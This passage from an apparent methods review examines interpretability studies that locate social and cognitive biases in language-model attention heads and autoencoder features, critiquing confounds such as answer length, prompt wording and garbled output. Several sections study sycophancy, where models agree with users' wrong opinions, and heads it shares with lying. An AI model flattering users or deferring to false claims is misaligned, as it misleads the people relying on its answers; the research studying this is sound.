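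SHIFT was tested against better baselines, one of which removes single neurons instead of features. This baseline chose its neurons using the balanced labels that SHIFT never uses, but it still did much worse than SHIFT, with 75.5% profession accuracy for Pythia and 65.1% for Gemma, because the neurons that carried gender also carried profession. This is good evidence that features separate the two better than neurons do.

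The other baseline, concept bottleneck probing, uses no autoencoder and trains a classifier only on how similar a text's activation is to the vectors for a list of concepts. It reached 83.3% for Pythia, below SHIFT's 88.5%. For Gemma it reached 90.2%, well above SHIFT's 76.0% before retraining but below its 95.0% afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to measure the quality of autoencoders rather than find the best way to remove a bias. They don't compare their ablations with established methods for erasing a concept, such as LEACE, which removes the information a linear classifier could use to detect it.

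SHIFT does have an advantage over a single difference direction, because a person can read the features and use outside knowledge to decide which differences should count. In the biased biographies, the average difference between the two classes mixes profession with gender, and no calculation on the class labels alone can separate them. Reading the features is most useful when nobody knows beforehand what the classifier relies on. Once the researcher knows that it is gender, deleting the pronouns and titles works about as well.

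## Is a head that affects a bias specialised for it?

Switching off a head can reduce a bias even if the head mostly does other work. "Bias head" may mean that the head *matters* for the bias, that it is *selective* (it matters more for the bias than for other tasks), or that it is *exclusive* (it does nothing else), and each of these claims needs its own test.

Ablation or patching, with random heads for comparison, can show that a head matters.

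To show that a head is specialised for a bias, the researcher must also ablate it on other tasks and compare each effect with that of removing random heads, because raw percentage points can mislead. In an invented example, removing a head lowers caving by 20 points and translation accuracy by 2. Removing a random head lowers caving by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and translation accuracy by 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The head's effect is therefore equally unusual on both tasks, at (20 − 2)/3 = 6 standard deviations above the random-head average for caving and (2 − 0.2)/0.3 = 6 for translation.

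A cross-over test does not need a common scale. The researcher picks one set of heads for the bias and another for a different task, then ablates each set in turn and measures the effect on both the bias and the task. If each set has a larger effect than the other on the behaviour it was picked for, both are selective. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

No list of tasks can prove that a head is used only for a bias, but finding one unrelated task that depends on the head is enough to show that it isn't. The best available test is probably to ablate the head on a large sample of ordinary text, find the tokens whose predictions change most, and check whether they all involve the bias. Kadem and Zheng describe a head in a four-layer transformer that does several jobs depending on context. They point out that ablating such a head shows that it is important but not what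 it does.

### Splitting a head's work into features

Sparse autoencoders can suggest what else a head does. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them on attention layers in several models, including every layer of GPT-2 small. Each autoencoder reads the stacked outputs of all the heads in a layer, before the output matrix. The feature's encoder weights split into one block per head, so its input is a sum:

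input to feature i = w_i^1 · r^1 + w_i^2 · r^2 + … + c_i

Here r^1 is the first head's output, w_i^1 is the block of weights for that head, and c_i is a constant. The feature's value is this sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

An invented layer has three heads and a feature that responds when the user has proposed an answer. If head 1's output is (3, 1) and its block of weights is (0.8, 0.6), its term is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0.

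| Prompt | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Constant | Feature value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 3.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 3.5 |
| Without the cue | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The cue raises the feature's value by 3.0, and head 1 supplies 2.8 of that. Head 2 adds a lot to the feature on both prompts, but the cue hardly changes its contribution. The researcher can look at the other features that head 1 contributes to and see what else it does. The researcher would still need an ablation to test whether the feature affects the bias.

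Kissane and colleagues also calculate each head's share in a way that doesn't depend on any particular text. They cut the feature's decoder direction into one block per head and divide each block's length by the sum of all the lengths. Blocks of length 0.8, 0.6 and 0 give shares of 57%, 43% and 0%.

For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, they took the ten features in which that head had the largest share and read the texts that activated them. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads seemed to do at least two different things, so they estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

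"At least 90%" is too strong. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed heads with a single role, because some patterns are hard to see from only a few features and because the autoencoder may have learned misleading features. Correcting such mistakes would lower the figure. But some of the 14 heads counted as having one role may have others, since ten related features don't prove that a head has only one. The 90% is a rough estimate for one small model, and it depends on human judgement of which features are related.

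The researchers confirmed one case of a head performing two tasks without using the autoencoder. From its features, head 2 in layer 10 appeared to both copy digits (as in a series of captions numbered "2/8", "5/8") and complete web addresses. The researchers wrote test texts for each task and ablated each head in the layer in turn. On both tasks, removing head 2 increased the model's prediction error more than removing any other head in the layer.

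The features can also distinguish heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. Their features suggested that one of them does this only when at least two tokens match. When Kissane and colleagues edited real texts so that only one token matched, that head's average attention to the token after the match fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's was still 0.43. Heads that seem to respond to the same misleading cues could differ in similar ways.

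### Narrow tasks and broad text

*HeadVis*, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, shows what a head does across a broad sample of text. The paper on it (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that this behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

One of their examples is directly relevant to misleading cues. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found a head that attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question and copies its letter. Yet none of the texts that activate this head most strongly is a multiple-choice question. In other texts, such as dialogues, the head seems to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single role, much broader than answering questions. But they looked at only a handful of examples in detail and don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

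Another head in the same model does seem to have unrelated roles. It helps measure line length by attending from one line break to the previous one, but it also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words. Its activations fall into three separate clusters, whereas those of the answer-selection head form one continuous cloud.

The answer-selection head is also a reason to doubt the 90% estimate. Someone who saw ten of its features, some about exam questions and others about dialogue, might well conclude wrongly that it had several unrelated roles. Autoencoders for attention layers make this mistake more likely because each feature can write in only one direction. Copying needs a different direction for each word, so the autoencoder splits it across many features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each predict one token by induction.

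Even if a head has several roles, they may be separable. Luger and colleagues point out that a head's output has many dimensions, so it can write unrelated signals in different directions that later components can distinguish. A single neuron can't do this. This gives some theoretical support to Jahan's approach of removing a few directions from a head instead of the whole head.

### Why a head attends where it does

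The autoencoders described so far split up what a head writes. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, also at Anthropic, use features to explain where it attends. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the residual-stream vectors at two positions. If autoencoders split both vectors into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

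score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + remaining terms

f_i and d_i are the values and directions of features at the attending position, and g_j and d_j are those at the position it may attend to. The remaining terms come from constants and reconstruction errors.

They applied this to a question about the year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. A "correct answer" feature was active on 1945, and it raised the attention scores of the heads that selected the answer. Features at the end of the prompt that indicated a multiple-choice question raised the scores further. Weakening the "correct answer" feature on 1945 and adding it to another option shifted the model's answer.

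The same analysis could show whether a head treats a user's opinion differently from other information. If a wrong suggestion activates the "correct answer" feature on the wrong option, the answer heads are working as usual on incorrect input, and the bias arises earlier in the model. If the heads instead attend to a separate feature for the user's opinion, they are responding to the opinion directly. Sun and colleagues' experiments on persuasion favour the first explanation, because a single direction determined which option the heads attended to. But they fitted that direction to the data and didn't break it down into features.

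Kamath and colleagues also found heads that check whether parts of a statement match. One group of heads attends from the colour to the fruit when the question is whether a banana is yellow, and another group does so when the question is whether a banana is red. The same heads appear to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Tests on fruit alone might have suggested that they were specialised for colour. Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels describe a head's role on the prompt they studied, and they don't expect that to be its only role on broader text.

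### Evidence for specialised heads

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Mirrors* that attention heads are specialised. They used GPT-4o to break 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each labelled with one of eight functions, such as finding information in the prompt (retrieval), remembering facts (recall) or calculation. Human annotators checked the labels. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the function from the heads' outputs, and used gradients to find the heads it relied on most.

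They then suppressed those heads. They report accuracy as the share of answers that stayed close to the model's original answer, so it doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. A cross-over test on retrieval and recall gave the following percentages of unaffected answers.

| Model | Heads suppressed | Retrieval | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 |
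| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 75.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.2 | 30.3 |

Qwen shows a clear double dissociation, but in Llama, suppressing the retrieval heads changed more of the recall answers than suppressing the recall heads did. On COMET, a second measure of similarity, suppressing the recall heads affected recall more than suppressing the retrieval heads in both models (in Llama, COMET fell to 56.9 and 72.1 respectively). The evidence that these heads are selective is therefore good for Qwen and mixed for Llama.

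In a smaller Llama model, the calculation heads mattered less for calculation than random heads did. Suppressing the calculation heads left 80% of the answers unaffected, while suppressing random heads left 70% unaffected.

In another experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the retrieval heads affected all the later answers in a chain of questions, whether they involved calculation, inference, logic or decisions. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence of a hierarchy in which advanced functions build on basic ones. But they suppressed the heads during the later steps too, so those steps may use the "retrieval" heads directly. They acknowledge that they assume each head has one function when it may have several. Their results therefore can't show that a head has only one function.

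Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, start from a concept instead of a task. Their method, Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD), represents the concept as a direction v, which can be the direction of an SAE feature. It scores each head by the average cosine between v and what the head adds to the residual stream, a_h:

score_h = mean over prompts of cos(a_h, v)

The three to ten highest-scoring heads form a "module", and the researchers multiply its output by a number s to strengthen or weaken it.

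Five of the 208 heads in the assistant version of Gemma-2-2B were selected for a "French" feature. Reversing these heads' output (s = −1) cut the share of 3,188 French questions answered in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. However, the heads may control the language of the answer in general, not just French. Repeating the test with German questions would help to settle this.

Su and colleagues' "San Francisco" heads had a wider effect. When the researchers reversed the heads' output, the model answered a request for five cities in California with New York, London, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Antonio. The researchers suggest that the SAE feature itself may have several meanings.

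They also amplified five "reasoning" heads. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 84.61% to 85.44%, while its score on one coding benchmark fell by 1.8 points. Both changes are small, but the gain is less than half the loss, so this is poor evidence that the heads are selective for reasoning.

SAMD's score doesn't measure selectivity either. It is computed only on prompts that involve the concept, so it can't show what the heads do on other text. It also doesn't depend on the size of a head's output. A head that adds a vector of length 0.1 with a cosine of 0.9 ranks above one that adds a vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.3, even though the first contributes 0.09 along v and the second contributes 3.

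Su and colleagues' image experiment shows that heads can be selective for a label without being exclusive to it. They chose three heads for each of 1,000 image labels in a vision model with 144 heads, so each head was chosen for about 21 labels on average. Reversing a label's three heads still disabled recognition of that label and, on average, left recognition of the others largely intact.

### Is any head specialised for bias?

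The evidence mostly suggests that heads that affect a bias are not specialised for it. For instance, when DiffHeads masked bias heads in Llama, the model became less accurate on mathematics and general knowledge.

Different kinds of sycophancy share heads too. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three proposed kinds, in which a model agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They produced these mainly by giving the model different personas. Ablation showed that all three kinds relied largely on the same heads, and that only the warm kind also had heads of its own. Those heads were identified by comparison with the other two kinds of sycophancy, so they may also be active in conversations without any sycophancy.

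*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identifies heads that sycophancy shares with lying. With all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B switched off, restoring two of the shared heads returned sycophancy to its normal rate of 32%. So a few heads can be enough to make a model agree, but it may not be agreeing for the usual reason. In Phi-4, restoring a single head produced a sycophancy rate of 41%, compared with 1% in the intact model. A model with one working head can barely combine information from different parts of the prompt, so it may be giving a default answer.

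Multi-purpose heads also appear outside research on bias. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports a few heads where adjusting the attention improves translation across different languages and linguistic phenomena.

Genadi and colleagues found limited overlap between their sycophancy directions and previously published directions for truthfulness. They infer that resisting a user's doubt and answering accurately depend on related but distinct mechanisms. They may be right, but the limited overlap doesn't show that different heads are involved, because the same head can write along both directions.

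Chen and colleagues come closest to showing that heads are selective for a bias. Ablating the opinion heads barely changed accuracy on plain questions. They also trained probes on the outputs of the opinion heads and the answer heads. When the user had stated a wrong opinion, the opinion heads' outputs strongly indicated the user's answer but not the correct one. When the user hadn't stated an opinion, they strongly indicated neither the correct answer nor the wrong one. The answer heads' outputs indicated whichever answer the model was about to give.

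However, these probes and ablations used only science questions on which the user's opinion was wrong. The opinion heads may also carry correct opinions. This seems likely because Gupta and colleagues found that reducing attention to cues removed most of the benefit of correct cues. The heads may even carry anything users say about themselves, such as a name or a preference. In that case, they would be selective for what the user says, and sycophancy would be one consequence.

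A convincing test of selectivity would therefore include tasks that closely resemble the bias. For sycophancy, these would involve using correct suggestions and other information from the user. For gender stereotypes, they would be tasks where gender is relevant, such as working out who "she" refers to. The researcher would run a cross-over test with heads chosen for those tasks, and include random heads for comparison. None of the studies of bias heads discussed here does all of this. DiffMask+ is designed to choose selective heads, but the study doesn't test what those heads do on other tasks.

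These studies also don't search broad text for a bias head's other roles, which they would need to do to show that the head serves only the bias. Such a head is unlikely in any case. Luger and colleagues remark that a model is unlikely to dedicate a whole head to multiple-choice questions, because they make up so little of its text. Multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint must be even rarer.

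## Do these methods isolate bias or something that accompanies it?

A component that responds only to biased prompts may be responding to their wording rather than to the bias. *CogBias*, for example, found this problem in its own first experiment.

### Probes that detected an instruction

The researchers tested whether a model's residual stream shows that a prompt is likely to draw a biased answer. They ran pairs of prompts through Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. At each of the 80 layers, they trained a linear probe on the last token's vectors to distinguish biased prompts from controls. One biased prompt told the model that a company's tool had recently failed, then asked how likely another company's new diagnostic equipment was to fail. The control had the same text but began with an instruction to think carefully and rely only on objective facts.

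The probes were right over 99% of the time, but they were already this accurate at the first layer, and at layer 40 they scored 100% on each of 30 kinds of judgement bias. A real representation of 30 different biases would probably take more processing and be clearer for some biases than for others. The researchers concluded that the probes were detecting the instruction, which only the controls contained. Shuffling the labels had lowered accuracy to about 50%, but that test only rules out luck and can't show what a probe detects.

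In the redesigned experiment, both prompts contain guidance of the same length about a mental shortcut. For judgement biases, one version says earlier examples "often provide reliable indicators of future performance", and the other says they "do not reliably predict future performance". The table gives the new probes' average accuracy in per cent, with the most accurate layer in brackets.

| Family | Example | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
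|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | An irrelevant number shifts an estimate | 99.8 (40) | 99.8 (40) |
| Information processing | The order of two texts decides which one the model prefers | 98.4 (28) | 97.9 (40) |
| Social | A stereotype fills a gap in the story | 93.8 (2) | 93.9 (79) |
| Response | The model favours the first option in a list | 99.6 (40) | 98.8 (79) |

The researchers take these results as strong evidence that the models represent bias-related reasoning. The redesign removes the original flaw but leaves a similar one. Each family has one fixed text for each side, so a probe can succeed by recognising a phrase such as "do not reliably". The held-out prompts contain the same phrases, so testing on them wouldn't reveal this.

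The problem is clearest in the guidance on information processing. The version meant to encourage the bias instead warns against it, stating that vivid events "often feel more frequent or likely than they actually are". The other version warns against the same mistake in different words, yet the probes distinguished the two about 98% of the time.

The researchers treated high accuracy in early layers as a sign of a confound, and the new probes also seem to have high accuracy there. If the averages cover all 80 layers, as they appear to, Llama's 99.82% for judgement means that the layers' error rates add up to 0.18 × 80 = 14.4 percentage points, so even the worst layer must be at least 85.6% accurate. For social bias, Llama's best layer is layer 2.

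Another problem is that the labels record which guidance a prompt contained, not whether the model's answer was biased. A better test would be to train the probes on several paraphrases of the guidance, test them on new paraphrases, and then check whether, among prompts with identical guidance, the probes predict which answers are biased.

### Steering with learned and random directions

*CogBias* also computed the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt and subtracted it from the residual stream while the models answered. At the best settings, this reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%.

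The researchers compared the learned directions with 100 random ones at the same strength, 1.5. Averaged over four families and two models, the learned directions lowered the bias score by 0.120 and the random ones by 0.113. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. A direction learned from one family also lowered the score about as much on the other families (0.13) as on its own (0.14). The researchers accept that these results fit a general disturbance of the model, but also say the learned directions did systematically better. Random directions did better in three of the eight comparisons in their table.

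A general disturbance can lower a bias score by damaging the model. In an early question-answering check, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5, and to zero at 1.0 and above. In the same round of experiments, the bias score reached exactly zero for every family in both models, at strengths between 3 and 8. A bias score of zero isn't evidence of fairness if the model can no longer answer questions correctly. The damage seems to vary. At a strength of 2.2, Qwen lost an average of 19 points on 25 later benchmarks, a serious loss but not a total collapse.

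The abstract of *CogBias* reports the 26–32% reduction alongside "negligible degradation" for Llama, but these results come from different settings. The large reductions in Llama required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. *CogBias* ran Llama's 25 benchmarks at a strength of 0.1, where the bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09.

### A head map that resembled answer length

Alam had a similar suspicion about DiffHeads, which looks for heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones. Fair answers tend to be longer because they usually include an explanation for not choosing a group. In the audit's data for Qwen-2.5-7B, unfair answers averaged 35 tokens and fair ones 105, so the "bias heads" might just be heads that are more active in short answers.

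The behaviour that DiffHeads tries to explain did replicate. Qwen gave unfair answers 80% of the time with direct prompts and 23% of the time with step-by-step prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 78% and 17%.

Alam then used the same scores to calculate two differences for every head, one between its average scores on unfair and fair answers, and the other between its average scores on long and short answers, regardless of fairness. Across all heads, the two differences had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Nine of Qwen's ten top heads for unfairness, and eight of Llama's, were also among the ten whose scores were lowest for long answers relative to short ones. Two halves of the data gave nearly the same map of heads, so the correlation wasn't due to noise.

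This looks like proof that the heads track length, but the same correlation could appear if none of them did. Suppose there are 50 unfair answers, 45 of them short, and 50 fair answers, 45 of them long. Suppose also that head h scores higher on unfair answers by an amount δ_h and doesn't respond to length at all. Short answers are 90% unfair and long answers 10% unfair, so

long minus short = 0.1 δ_h − 0.9 δ_h = −0.8 δ_h

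Each head's length score is −0.8 times its fairness score, so the two have a correlation of exactly −1. Heads that responded only to length would give the same correlation. When two properties occur together this often, comparing maps can't show which one the heads respond to.

### Changing the length by instruction

Alam therefore ran an experiment to separate unfairness from answer length. The model answered the same 60 questions under four prompts. Two were the original direct and step-by-step prompts. Of the two new ones, the verbose prompt asked the model to state its choice and explain it in detail, and the terse prompt asked for one short sentence. The new prompts produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which the original data lacked. Alam used the ten heads selected earlier for all four prompts.

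| Prompt | Correlation of head score with unfair label | Correlation of head score with length | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.725 | −0.025 | 60 |
| Verbose | 0.387 | −0.277 | 60 |
| Direct | 0.780 | −0.679 | 60 |
| Step-by-step | 0.615 | 0.224 | 40 |

Scores correlated positively with the label under every prompt, while their correlation with length changed sign. Terse answers averaged ten tokens, and length explained 1% of the variation in their scores. Pooling all the answers would have hidden this, because the pooled correlation with length was −0.758. Alam predicted that the heads would track length and reports that the prediction failed.

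Length can't be the whole explanation, because the score still followed the label in the terse answers, where length hardly varied. Length may still affect the score, though, since a property that barely varies can't explain much variation, and the correlation with length remained strong under the direct prompt.

The choice among the four prompts explained 64% of the variation in scores overall. Answer length alone explained 43%, the label alone 27%, and the two together 52%. The effect of the prompt didn't follow answer length. Terse prompts (answers averaging about 10 tokens) and step-by-step prompts (about 384) both raised the score, while verbose prompts (about 165) lowered it.

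Most of the unfair answers come from direct prompts, so DiffHeads could select a head just because it responds to the style of the prompt. The experiment can't show which aspect of the prompt is responsible, because the wording, the instruction's position and the answer format all changed together.

The questions also asked the model to adopt a persona. In a separate test on Qwen, 96.7% of answers were unfair with the persona and 18.0% without it. When Alam tried to select heads without the persona, only 5 of the 60 direct answers were unfair, too few for a useful comparison. The heads were therefore selected in an artificial situation and may be partly involved in adopting the persona.

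### Unfairness and the name of a group

Ruling out length as the main explanation doesn't show that the heads respond to unfairness. In the terse answers, the fairness label almost coincided with whether the answer named one of the groups. The figures that Alam reports imply this table:

| | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

phi = (47 × 12 − 0 × 1) / √(47 × 13 × 48 × 12) ≈ 0.95

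The zero follows from the labelling rule, which calls an answer unfair only if it finds a group's name. The 12 is an empirical finding about how the model declines, which it does in a short sentence with phrases such as "not determined by gender". Length and the presence of a name explained 53.4% of the variation in head scores, length and the label explained 55.0%, and all three explained 55.8%. Once length and either the name or the label are known, the other adds little.

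Naming a group is more closely tied to bias than answer length is. When a model is asked whether men or women are more trustworthy, choosing one is the biased behaviour. But a head that helps write the name of any group in any sentence would get the same score as a head that promotes the biased choice. One way to separate naming a group from choosing one would be to collect refusals that name both groups and choices that name neither, such as "the first one". Alam suggests other changes, including comparing the probabilities of fixed answers and using the same prompt for fair and unfair examples.

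DiffHeads uses the same judge to decide which answers count as unfair when selecting heads and to measure whether unfairness has fallen after ablation. Using different questions for the two stages prevents the method from memorising particular questions, but it doesn't help if the judge is responding to whether an answer names a group. Heads that affect naming would then be selected, and ablating them would appear to reduce unfairness. Yang and colleagues recognised this problem and tested heads chosen with SEAT on a second measure of bias.

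The scoring formula is circular in another way. It compares each head's output with a reference direction built from the answer's tokens, which the heads helped produce. A head can therefore score highly partly because it helped create that direction.

### Switching off the selected heads

DiffHeads could still be useful if switching off the heads it selects made answers fairer, whatever those heads represent. Alam tested this on 80 new questions. The original paper doesn't specify which layer the reference direction comes from, so Alam tried both the head's own layer and the last layer. In Qwen, the two versions shared only two of their ten heads. For comparison, Alam drew ten random sets of heads per model, replacing each selected head with another from the same layer.

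The table gives the percentage of classifiable answers that were unfair. The random ranges exclude one set for Qwen and two for Llama because more than 20% of those sets' answers were unclassifiable.

| Heads switched off | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 70.8 |
| Selected, own-layer direction | 87.3 | 79.5 |
| Selected, last-layer direction | 77.5 | 58.2 |
| Random sets, lowest to highest | 64.1 to 100.0 | 60.3 to 88.6 |

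Three of the four selected sets left unfairness about the same or raised it. The only apparent improvement was in Llama, where unfairness fell 12.7 points, but that set left 31% of the answers unclassifiable.

Depending on the draw, a random set in Qwen could have lowered unfairness by 12 points or raised it by 24. Studies of bias heads often test only one random set, which gives little indication of how far the score can move by chance. This makes Han and colleagues' random baselines, which raised unfairness in Llama by 10 and 18 points, hard to interpret.

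Still, the original study reported reductions of 21 points in Qwen and 29 in Llama with single-message questions, more than any usable random set of heads produced in the audit. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and labels, but it suggests that a lucky choice of heads isn't enough to explain the original result.

Ten random sets are enough to show a wide spread, but not to establish significance at the usual 5% level. If m of N random sets do at least as well as the selected one, the p-value is

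p = (m + 1) / (N + 1)

Even when the selected set beats all ten random sets, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random sets. The random sets also need to match the selection being tested. Alam matched Qwen's random sets to the heads chosen with the last-layer direction, so they aren't a proper baseline for the other version, whose heads are mostly in earlier layers.

Alam also did not find the concentration of bias heads in late layers that Han and colleagues propose. With the own-layer direction, the last four layers held 6.7% of the total preference for unfair answers in Qwen and 7.3% in Llama. An even spread across layers would have given them 14.3% and 12.5%.

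### Damaged text that counts as fair

Llama's apparent improvement shows how much can depend on the treatment of broken answers. Of the 80 answers, 25 were unclassifiable, and 32 of the other 55 were unfair:

- leaving out the unclassifiable answers gives 32/55, or 58%
- counting them as fair gives 32/80, or 40%
- counting them as unfair gives 57/80, or 71%

The last figure is almost the same as the 70.8% measured with no heads switched off. Alam had set a limit of 20% unclassifiable answers for every test and excluded this one for exceeding it. An earlier version of the audit had counted unclassifiable answers as not unfair, so damage to the model looked like an improvement.

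In a separate test on 100 questions, switching off one random set in Qwen meant that 19 answers no longer counted as unfair. Fourteen of the 19 showed signs of damage, such as "People from the the north". After Alam removed all the damaged answers, no significant effect remained.

DiffHeads may have the same problem. Han and colleagues instruct their judge to output "exactly Fair or Unfair", so it has no category for garbled replies. The judge might call a garbled reply fair if it chooses neither group, because such a reply doesn't fit the definition of unfair very well. Han and colleagues checked the altered models on mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but these tests don't show whether the answers to the fairness questions were still coherent. Garbled replies could explain some of the improvement, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

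Alam points to an earlier example of this problem in a 2026 paper by Dasu and colleagues on pruning attention heads. In one of the paper's tables, random pruning had the best bias score in its row, but perplexity was about a million times higher than in the unpruned model.

### A positive control

An ablation can also fail to reduce measured bias because the experiment was faulty. The heads may still have been on, there may have been too few questions, or the labelling may have been too crude to register a change. Alam had to discard two runs because the code had silently stopped switching off the heads, and the results looked just like those of an ablation with no effect. Alam now checks that an ablation changes the model's next-token probabilities before interpreting its effect on fairness.

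A positive control, a test in which the same procedure does find an effect, addresses the other two possibilities. Alam reversed the selection rule to find heads that scored highly on fair answers but not on unfair ones. Switching off these heads consistently changed how often both models refused. The score, code, questions and labels were the same as before, so the experiment could detect a change of this size.

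In one of the two Qwen versions, the selected heads and the reversed set had the same effect on refusals, so the reversed set doesn't show that DiffHeads separates biased heads from fair ones. Alam suggests that the comparison may find heads related to refusing in general rather than to stereotypes. This is plausible because the labels define fairness largely as refusal, but Alam doesn't claim to have shown it.

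### How much the audit settles

The audit is careful, but Alam, its only author, also supplied all the human labels used to check the automatic ones. The audit covers two models, both compressed to 4-bit precision, and Alam didn't test whether the compression changes the ranking of heads.

A set of rules, rather than a language model, labels the answers. The rules agreed with the human labels on 87% of 120 answers. They use only the first 250 characters, and agreement was 91% for answers within this limit but 70% for longer ones. Switching off the selected heads more than doubled the average answer length in two of the tests, so the rules were least reliable for the answers whose labels mattered most. Alam estimates that correcting for this would make the selected heads look worse, but that estimate rests on very few long answers.

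Alam lists as another limitation the use of 60 questions to select heads, compared with 2,516 in the original study. That gap appears smaller in the published version of DiffHeads, which reports that Han and colleagues identified the heads with 100 samples kept separate from the evaluation questions. The evaluations differ more in size, since Alam used 80 questions and Han and colleagues used 2,516.

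The published version also answers part of the criticism of the judge. Alam says the original study reports no validation, but the published version adds two more language models as judges and a human evaluation, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one judge's mistakes. If all the judges use the same definition of fairness, however, their agreement can't show that the definition separates bias from naming a group.

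Han and colleagues also tested DiffHeads on BBQ, in which the model chooses from a list of answers. The unfairness score was 13.56 with direct prompts, 7.23 with step-by-step prompts and 5.45 with DiffHeads. They argue that refusing can't lower this score, so the reduction must come from less biased decisions.

A model could do better on BBQ's ambiguous questions without reasoning any more fairly. The correct answer to these questions is an option such as "Can't be determined", so a model that had become more reluctant to choose a person would score higher. Each question also has a version with enough information to answer it. If DiffHeads made the model more reluctant in general, accuracy on that version should fall. Separate results for the two versions would help to show whether this happened.

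Han and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Their paper links to a code repository, so the most useful next step would be to run the original code with Alam's random sets and checks for damaged text. Doing so would also show which reference direction they used. Until then, we can't rule out that Alam tested a somewhat different method from the one that produced the published results.

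### Do the same objections apply to minimal pairs?

Methods that compare two fixed texts differing in one word, such as Jahan's pronoun pairs, avoid the problem of response length and don't use an automatic judge to sort texts into fair and unfair. But the naming problem is worse for these methods. If two sentences differ only in "he" or "she", the comparison will pick out every head that responds to the pronoun, including heads that only track who is being discussed.

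A second pair of sentences, without the stereotype, would help isolate bias. For example, a researcher could swap the pronoun in a sentence about a nurse and in one about a guest, then measure how each head's output changes along a fixed direction.

| Head | Change in the nurse sentence | Change in the guest sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

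Head 1 ranks first on the nurse sentence alone, but head 2 ranks first when the guest sentence is subtracted, because head 1 responds to gender almost equally in both sentences. The result still depends on the comparison noun having no gender stereotype of its own, so a researcher would need to use many nouns, not just "guest".

Studies of misleading cues already include some controls of this kind. For example, Owusu and colleagues replaced the anchor with a string of X's, and Chen and colleagues swapped the labels.

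### Do they apply to SAE features?

Using SAE features instead of attention heads doesn't remove a confound, because the features are ranked on the same two groups of inputs. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, the critique discussed earlier, gives an example in which most of the de-biasing came from features for single words.

One advantage of features over heads is that researchers can read the texts that activate them. If someone ranked features on the redesigned *CogBias* prompts, a feature for the phrase "do not reliably" might rank near the top. Reading the texts that activate it would make it obvious that the ranking had picked out a phrase rather than bias, which a head's score would not reveal.

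Reading examples is less helpful when the confound is spread across the whole answer. A feature that activates on explanations might separate fair from unfair answers because refusals usually contain explanations. A researcher reading its examples could easily conclude that it represents fairness. As with the invented feature for "honestly", the researcher has to hold the suspected confound fixed. Alam's four prompts could be used for this. A feature that separates fair from unfair answers under each prompt is a better candidate than one that separates them only when the prompts are pooled.

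Damaged text is also a risk when researchers switch off features, especially if they forget to restore the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

### Four checks

Alam recommends four checks for studies that locate bias in heads. With small changes, they also suit studies of features.

| Check | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the components by another property, such as answer length, using the same data | The bias ranking may follow that property | A correlation can't show which property is responsible |
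| Switch off ten or more matched random sets and report the range | How far the bias score moves without a special choice of components | Ten sets can't establish significance at the 5% level |
| Look for damaged text in the scored answers and state how unclassifiable answers count | Whether the model only seems fairer because its answers are broken | Automatic checks miss some damage |
| Change the suspected confound experimentally while keeping the components fixed | Whether the score follows the confound or the label | It only works for confounds that someone has thought of |

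Alam also recommends a positive control where the method allows one.

For the third check, Alam's program looks for doubled words, repeated lines, a small vocabulary, copied prompts and repeated four-token sequences. It doesn't detect ordinary spelling mistakes, and it wrongly flagged some long answers because their headings and lists were repetitive, so someone still needs to read a sample of the answers.

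The fourth check takes the most work because it needs new prompts and new answers, but in the audit it changed the conclusion. Before the experiment with four prompts, Alam had tried several other correlational controls, including weaker personas and a fixed 12-token scoring window, and they all pointed to length. The whole audit took an estimated 40 hours or less on one free cloud GPU, so most research groups could run all four checks.

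## Would a different run, dataset or model give the same answer?

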